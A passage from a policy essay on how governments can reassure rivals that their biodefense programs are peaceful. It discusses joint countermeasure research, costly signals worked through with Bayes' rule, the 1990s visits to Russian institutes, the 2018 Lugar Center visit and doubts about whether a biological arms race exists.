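| Could it protect an attacker's own troops? | Yes, against that agent | Yes, against several | Yes, if the attacker prepares early |
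| Does it help the victim of a surprise attack? | Only if the victim guessed the right agent | Yes, if the drug works on it | Yes, after some months |

The third row is a problem for Tucker's claim. A drug that protects soldiers against ten agents lets an attacker choose among ten weapons, so a pessimistic observer could find it more threatening than a single vaccine. A rapid platform can also remove a warning sign. Analysts might notice a country stockpiling an anthrax vaccine, but a country that can make any vaccine in 100 days has less need for a stockpile. The GAO also points out that some vaccine production equipment can produce weapons.

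Faster countermeasure development still helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker knows the agent in advance and can spend three years on a vaccine for its troops. The victim starts on the day of the outbreak, so cutting development from a year to 100 days helps it far more. A country that invests in speed is mostly preparing for outbreaks it does not expect, and it would need that speed less if it were planning an attack.

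Nobody seems to have tested whether rivals react this way. Tucker's claim is convincing for the research, because broad-spectrum work avoids the most suspicious experiments, but "unequivocally" is too strong for the finished product. If only one country can make a broad-spectrum drug, it gains an advantage because it can protect its own troops during an attack. That advantage is much smaller if its rivals can make the drug too. Broad-spectrum work is therefore better suited to a consortium than to a national program.

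Joint countermeasure research suits the threat from AI-designed viruses. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that defense against AI-enabled attacks depends above all on being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. If this is right, a consortium could do most of its useful work without designing or handling any AI-designed agent. AI should also give the consortium plenty of candidate countermeasures to test. Kaelber estimates that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. Partners would then need each other less for ideas than for testing and manufacturing, which outsiders can also observe more easily.

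### Skills, money and leaks

A partner may use what it learns from joint research in a weapons program. The GAO took seriously the risk that American money could keep Russian weapons scientists in practice and free Russian money for the institutes that stayed closed. The three US departments involved acknowledged these risks but thought it more dangerous to leave the scientists for others to hire. According to RFE/RL, Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel laureate who chaired the Academy's committee, called the risk "genuine" but low if the partners controlled and monitored their projects. The Acronym Institute quotes Floyd Spence, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, urging Congress to watch for unintended consequences.

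Officials from several agencies reviewed each proposal, and the Energy Department refused to fund new projects that reviewers rated high-risk. The Moscow center paid grants directly into scientists' bank accounts so that their institutes could not divert the money. Each institute had to promise not to do weapons research or help countries that might. Officials at three institutes told the GAO that they had turned down questionable offers from such countries because of this promise. The auditors did not test how well the safeguards worked. In later testimony, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the auditors said that Washington had limited ability to show that its aid was working, because Russia restricted access and scientists' motives are hard to measure.

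In 2000, the strongest argument for accepting the risk of joint research was that it gave biologists who were short of work an alternative to being recruited by Iran. That argument no longer applies to the most important partners, because Chinese biologists are not short of work. A consortium with rivals should therefore choose research that would teach participants little about making an agent more harmful, such as work on clinical trials, diagnostic tests and vaccines that don't need refrigeration.

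The consortium should worry less about free riding than about members that pay in full but keep their laboratories closed. The National Research Council notes that Russia was slow to keep its promises to share the direct costs. But a country that pays little and still opens its laboratories is contributing what the others most want. The consortium could make access to laboratories a condition of membership.

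Rivals may also fear that a new vaccine will protect an attacker's troops. Armies have ordinary reasons to want vaccines, since disease killed more soldiers than weapons did in most conflicts, as Gavi's *Defensive manoeuvres* points out. An army would look more suspicious if it vaccinated all its troops against a disease that is absent from the places where they serve. Sharing how to make the vaccine reduces the attacker's advantage only if the other side can produce enough doses.

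Each additional partner makes leaks more likely, and a consortium cannot prevent them all. It can limit the damage by restricting information about defensive gaps to a small group. Close contact between partners also has some security benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that US participants in the Russian programs found that personal and institutional ties could help prevent the spread of weapons skills. A scientist who knows the foreign team is more likely to hear if someone makes that team a suspicious offer.

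### Starting with China

The United States and China are a long way from sharing a biodefense laboratory. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes a decade of declining scientific ties, driven by political tension, American fears of espionage and China's wish to depend less on foreign technology.

Unofficial contacts continue through a dialogue among experts from China, the United States, Russia and other countries, whose working group on AI and biology met in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025. The dialogue produced INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, whose supporters include Tianjin University's biosafety center, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They want each government to name an official technical contact for AI and biology and share information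 about threats. Goldsmith would go further and let American intelligence agencies exchange some information with China about dangerous open-source models, since terrorists could use them against either country.

None of the dialogue's 20 recommendations calls for joint work on countermeasures, but the official contacts could arrange a first project. A diagnostic test for new strains of flu would be a sensible choice. Both countries need one, and neither would have to reveal its threat characterization work to develop it. The countries could exchange two or three scientists for a year, publish the test and let any country manufacture it. If a strange outbreak later made each government suspect the other, both would have scientists who knew the other's laboratory and could call someone there.

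## Whether openness reassures rivals

A Chinese scientist who spends a year with an American flu team may come home convinced that the team is harmless. Officials in Beijing could reply that a government with a secret weapons program would also have chosen a harmless team to host visitors. The same objection applies to every proposal for openness, because a statement, a visit or a joint project reassures a rival only if a government with a secret weapons program would find it hard to do the same.

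### Costs that fall on the guilty

Political scientists call an action of this kind a costly signal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes four types and applies them to AI. Each has a counterpart in biodefense:

- Tying hands. The government makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as the pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents.
- Sunk costs. It pays at the start, for example by building a secure research environment with an outside operator.
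- Installment costs. It commits to keep paying, for example by filing an AI supplement and hosting visitors every year.
- Reducible costs. It pays up front but can recover some of the cost later, as when a joint project produces a vaccine that the country needs anyway.

To reassure rivals, an openness measure must hurt a weapons program much more than an honest one. Spending money is not enough, because a government with a large weapons program could also build a $100 million visitor center. Letting foreign experts choose which laboratory to visit would cause an honest program to lose a few days of work, but it could expose a secret weapons program.

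Openness can expose gaps in a country's defenses, so some governments with purely defensive programs will refuse it. A rival therefore can't treat every refusal as proof of a weapons program.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much the difficulty of imitating a defensive program matters. In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a country's biodefense program is offensive. It also thinks that 60% of defensive programs would open up, but only 30% of offensive ones.

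In a hypothetical group of 100 countries in this position, 80 have defensive programs, of which 48 open up, and 20 have offensive programs, of which six open up. Six of the 54 open programs are therefore offensive, or about 11%. Among the 46 that stay closed, 14 are offensive, or about 30%. The rival's estimate of the chance that a country's program is offensive should fall from 20% to 11% if the country opens up, and rise to 30% if it refuses.

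If openness were easier to fake, so that half of offensive programs also opened up, the rival's estimate of the probability that the program is offensive would fall only to 17%.

| Offensive programs that would open up | Rival's belief after openness | Rival's belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 36% |
| 30% | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 17% | 24% |
| 60%, the same as defensive programs | 20% | 20% |

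The calculation is quicker with odds. Suppose the rival starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the program is offensive. If the program opens up, the rival multiplies those odds by the share of offensive programs that would open up, divided by the share of defensive programs that would. If those shares are 30% and 60%, the odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

A small change in belief may not change what the rival does. If the rival would start its own program whenever it was more than 15% sure that this one was offensive, a fall to 11% would prevent that, but a fall to only 17% would not. A rival that started out 80% sure would still be 67% sure after the same evidence that brought the first rival down to 11%.

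The introduction to Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites a study of the 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a program or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Countries have often been wrongly suspected, but suspicion has been right often enough that a country without a program needs to offer rivals more than its word.

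A refusal to open up is more informative when openness is common. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that a program is offensive. If 95% of defensive programs and 30% of offensive ones opened up, a refusal would raise that estimate to 78%. If the figures were 6% and 3%, a refusal would barely change it. Peaceful governments therefore have a reason to open up even when their own rivals seem satisfied, because each one that does makes it harder for a weapons program to stay closed without attracting attention.

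In experiments based on a theory of reassurance, cooperative signals helped well-meaning players recognize each other, but much less than the theory predicted. Players who began with little trust often failed to cooperate even when both sides meant well.

### The four proposals under this test

A published research agenda is the easiest of the four to fake, as the Soviet Union's CBM returns showed. A general statement of aims should hardly change a rival's beliefs, but specific entries that a defector or an invoice could contradict should have more effect.

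Independent review barely constrains a weapons program if the government picks loyal members and decides what they see. It constrains the program more if outsiders control the money and can take a complaint to the legislature. Suppose a board has five outside members, each with a 10% chance of exposing illegal work within a year of learning about it. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one would expose it in the first year would be 41%. A dishonest government would therefore hide its worst projects from the board, so a rival should ask how anyone would notice a hidden project before asking how strict the board is.

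Any government can sign a pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents, but the pledge hinders a weapons program only where insiders can report a breach and somebody can punish it. The same pledge is therefore better evidence of peaceful intent from some countries than from others, which complicates a treaty that treats its members as equals.

Joint countermeasure research is hard to fake when foreign colleagues are present every day. But a weapons program could also gain skills and a vaccine from it, so a dishonest government might be more eager to join than an honest one. Such a government could still keep its military laboratories closed, as Russia did in the 1990s.

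A second measure adds reassurance if a weapons program would need a separate deception to get past it. In the example, a second piece of evidence as good as the first would lower the rival's belief from 11% to about 6%. A tour of declared sites would add less than that, because a program that has left a laboratory out of its declaration will also leave it out of the tour. Letting visitors choose the site, or comparing the declaration with a supplier's records, would provide a separate check.

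### The visits to Russia

The most ambitious attempt at openness between rivals began after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989. Under American and British pressure, President Gorbachev invited experts from both countries to visit four institutes in January 1991. Negotiating the terms took so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

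At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Vector, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines left over from the program that President Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who was on the team and defected in 1992, later said the trip had convinced him that the United States had no weapons program, but his government's public position did not change.

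In September 1992 the US, UK and Russia tried to make the visits regular. Their joint statement recorded Russia's assurance that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs. The statement also covered much of what the four proposals would do. Working groups were to discuss periodic reports to legislatures and the public on biological research, cooperation on defenses, and long-term exchanges of scientists. Russia agreed that independent scientists would help investigate doubts about compliance.

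Very little of this happened. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, British and American experts had visited five nonmilitary sites by January 1994. In a later Hansard answer, a minister said that a single working group had met twice, both times in 1994.

Russia held an inquiry, led by senior Russian academics, into Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers asked the questions while the official investigators mostly watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, which frustrated the observers. Rivals offered independent review have reason to be wary, because a government has easily imitated it before.

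The visits were more informative. The experts found aerosol test chambers, large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But Russia defined the sites narrowly, so the experts could not fully explore neighboring buildings, and it never opened its military laboratories. Its eventual account of the Soviet program fell far short of what the other two governments expected.

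Russia also insisted on return visits, which let it make accusations of its own. When its experts asked to see two Pfizer sites in 1994, the company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. The process ended in 1996, when the United States did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. The drug industry's anger at the visits later contributed to the American decision to reject the inspection protocol in 2001.

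These visits worked better as detection than as reassurance. They confirmed what Pasechnik had described and made the visitors more suspicious, rightly, because the program had been offensive. The visits are therefore poor evidence about what happens when a country with no offensive program opens up.

### The Lugar Center

Georgia's experience is closer to that case. The Lugar Center is a public health laboratory in Tbilisi that the United States helped set up, and nine American military staff worked there in 2018. That autumn a Russian general, Igor Kirillov, claimed that illegal experiments at the center had killed more than 73 people, as reported in Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center*. The head of Georgia's disease control center called the allegations slander.

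Georgia had already invited every BWC member to send experts. Russia declined, according to a US statement quoted by Agenda.ge. In November, 19 experts and diplomats from 17 countries spent two days at the center. They included visitors from Iraq, Kazakhstan, Mali and Myanmar, and Germany paid the travel costs of those who asked. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) records that the team saw every area, including the American unit, and found nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The team's findings also matched Georgia's CBM return.

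Lentzos (2018), in *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia*, calls the visit exemplary but describes how politics intruded. Television crews filmed the visitors as they got off the bus. Georgia's deputy foreign minister told the room that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda". Many of the government experts could not ask questions in front of the cameras. The visitors had no real disagreements about what they had seen, yet they took nearly three hours to agree on 11 paragraphs because they knew how governments would use the text.

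The visit did not stop the accusations. Caucasian Knot reports that Russia later demanded that its own experts be allowed into all the center's buildings, and that Georgia responded by offering another visit under the BWC. A skeptic might reasonably distrust a tour arranged by the host, but Russia had turned down a chance to send someone on the first one. A government that wanted to know what was in the building would probably have gone, and objected afterwards if any areas were off limits.

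### The complaint about Ukraine

In 2022, Russia made accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. When consultations among the BWC's members ended that September without agreement, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission to investigate.

The Council voted on the proposal on 2 November. It needed nine votes, but only Russia and China supported it. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and all ten elected members abstained.

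Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), conclude that world opinion outside Russia and its allies seems to have rejected the claims. The vote supports only the weaker conclusion that ten governments from several regions were not persuaded to back an investigation. They abstained rather than voting against one, and some may have wanted to avoid a quarrel between nuclear powers, whatever they thought of the laboratories.

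### Doubters and accusers

Openness can change the mind of a rival that is unsure, but it can do little about one that gains from making the accusation, because that rival's public statements do not depend on what it believes. After the Tbilisi visit, Lentzos wrote an article, reposted by Hot Air as *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger* (2018), arguing that the Russian campaign had grown in response to scrutiny of Moscow over chemical weapons. She thought Russia probably also wanted to discredit Western influence.

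CISSM, the University of Maryland center, says that the Russian government knows "with absolute certainty" that its charges about Georgia and Ukraine are false. Outsiders can't see what Russian officials believe, and some officials may believe their own side's propaganda. Russia's conduct over the Lugar Center supports a weaker claim, that evidence from the laboratory was not going to change Russia's public position.

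The same government can contain both kinds of rival. An intelligence analyst may want to know whether a foreign laboratory is dangerous, while the foreign ministry wants a story for television. Alibek's visit to America suggests that openness can reassure the analyst even when the official line stays the same. Openness may still be worthwhile in such cases, because the analyst's private report could affect whether the government starts its own program.

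A government can try to tell doubters from accusers by asking what evidence would settle the matter before it provides any. A doubter should be able to name something specific, such as a log, a sample or an interview, and drop the question once it has a good answer. An accuser will tend to answer vaguely or raise suspicions about another building. The method is imperfect, because a careful doubter may also raise new questions after seeing a laboratory. But if the government writes down the rival's answer, it can later show other countries whether the rival kept to it.

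Openness also has a drawback when the rival is making accusations, since every published document gives it more to quote out of context. A false accusation can harm the accused if others believe it. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons production.

### What third countries gain

Openness may be most valuable to governments that are neither making nor facing accusations, which is most of them. They vote at the UN and decide whether to buy a vaccine or host a foreign-funded laboratory, but they have few intelligence officers who could check a claim about a virus.

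A third country can also apply Bayes' rule to the accusation. If Russia would accuse 90% of harmless American-backed laboratories and 95% of harmful ones, an accusation should raise a neutral government's estimate of the chance that a laboratory is harmful from 20% to only 21%. A government that accuses nearly every laboratory therefore gives others little useful warning, and an accusation from a country that seldom makes them would deserve much more attention.

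The Tbilisi visit gave 17 countries their own source of information. The visiting team's leader, for example, worked for Malaysia's defense ministry, so Malaysian diplomats who heard the next accusation could ask a colleague who had been inside the building. They would probably find that colleague more persuasive than an American fact sheet.

Nine of the 17 countries, including Iraq, Malaysia and Mali, put their names to the paper that presented the findings in Geneva. The other eight did not, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. The 17 countries' choices are still a better measure of success than Russia's reaction. A government that opens its program could track whether third countries repeat an accusation, ask more specific questions or agree to join a project. It should write down beforehand what it expects, because officials who organized an expensive visit will be tempted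 to count polite remarks as success.

### Openness without enforcement

Clarisse Bertherat and three colleagues at UNIDIR accept that secrecy can help start weapons programs. In their essay in Paxton's collection, they recount how patchy knowledge of Germany's sabotage of animals in the First World War stirred other countries' interest in biological weapons. But they think openness alone is unlikely to discourage such programs. It would also need a channel for resolving questions, protected from politics as far as possible, and a way to investigate violations and enforce the ban. States hostile to the West are unlikely to trust Western groups that analyze public data, so even good evidence from those groups may not persuade them.

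Waiting for the missing parts is a problem because the countries most likely to need investigating can block them. In 2022, Russia used both the treaty's consultation procedure and its route to the Security Council, and neither settled anything. Better procedures would help countries with sincere doubts, but they would help less when the accuser has a veto. Meanwhile, openness can still inform doubters and third countries. Bertherat and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that like-minded countries could agree on a series of visits among themselves.

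An AI log that an American company checks may reassure Canada but not Iran. A government that wants to reassure suspicious countries should let their experts, or experts they choose, compare the log with the bill.

### Whether there is an arms race to prevent

Cross and Carus raise a more basic doubt. If advances in biology and AI do not push states toward biological weapons, governments have less reason to give up secrets to calm each other. Carus is not a critic of biodefense, since he defended threat characterization in his 2005 article with Petro.

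Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and at most ten at any one time, in the late 1970s. Most of the programs were small and never produced an effective weapon. Countries lost interest mainly because the weapons had little military use, though the strong taboo against them also helped. Biology has advanced greatly since then, but the number of programs has not risen to match. Cross and Carus also find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past programs, and note that years of Russian accusations have not led any other country to start one.

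Their history is a useful corrective to the two-capitals example at the start of this subject, which shows how a prudent rival might reason, not how rivals usually behave. Still, it leaves room for three replies. They concede that fear of German weapons helped motivate the Allied programs of the Second World War, and that American advocates used poor intelligence about Germany to justify a program they already wanted. Openness could have removed that justification, even if it was never the real reason for the program.

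They also argue that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small secret program. If so, nobody can be very confident that few programs exist now. Large military programs leave more traces, so there is better evidence against a large-scale arms race than against a few teams of modelers.

The past may also be a poor guide if AI makes the weapons more useful. Glenn Cross himself has written about this possibility with Al Mauroni. According to an annotated bibliography for the *Biosecurity 2026* workshop by Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026), Mauroni and Cross (2025) argue that biotechnology and AI let China develop more tailored options for a regional war, although public sources do not prove that it has an offensive program. This is a claim about what China could do, which Cross and Carus would distinguish from what it wants to do. But a cautious American planner who reads it will probably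 recommend more threat characterization, which Chinese planners will notice.

Even if suspicion does not produce new weapons, it can stop countries from sharing samples during an outbreak or lead them to cut off useful research. The case for openness does not depend entirely on the risk of an arms race. But if Cross and Carus are right, a government should sacrifice less for openness and withhold more when it conflicts with security.

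### Whether agreement is realistic

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) is skeptical for political reasons. News in August that researchers had used AI to design viruses was followed by calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons, which Lewis describes as "disconnected from reality". He argues that an agreement would need a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a shared wish to act on it. In his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States.

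Lewis adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, which rules out starting at the UN, but an agreement without China would have limited value. China might also negotiate to slow American progress. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, he says, it proposed limits that would cover American weapons but not its own. He also thinks AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but no easier to use.

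One answer is that political openings can appear suddenly. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw one in the president's offer to lead an effort to enforce the BWC with AI. More than a year later, the offer has had little visible effect on the talks in Geneva, so Lewis has the stronger argument so far.

Most of the four proposals do not require an agreement with a rival. A government can publish an AI supplement, create a review board or limit its own secrecy without asking Russia or China, and Georgia invited international visitors to its laboratory without a new treaty. Lewis's conditions apply mainly to joint research with a rival and to any rule that both sides must follow.

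A government that acts alone has no guarantee that its rivals will reciprocate. It should begin with measures it would keep even if rivals never copied them, such as a review board that also catches unsafe experiments. It can hold back more intrusive measures, such as letting foreign experts choose which laboratory to visit, and offer to adopt them when a rival does the same.
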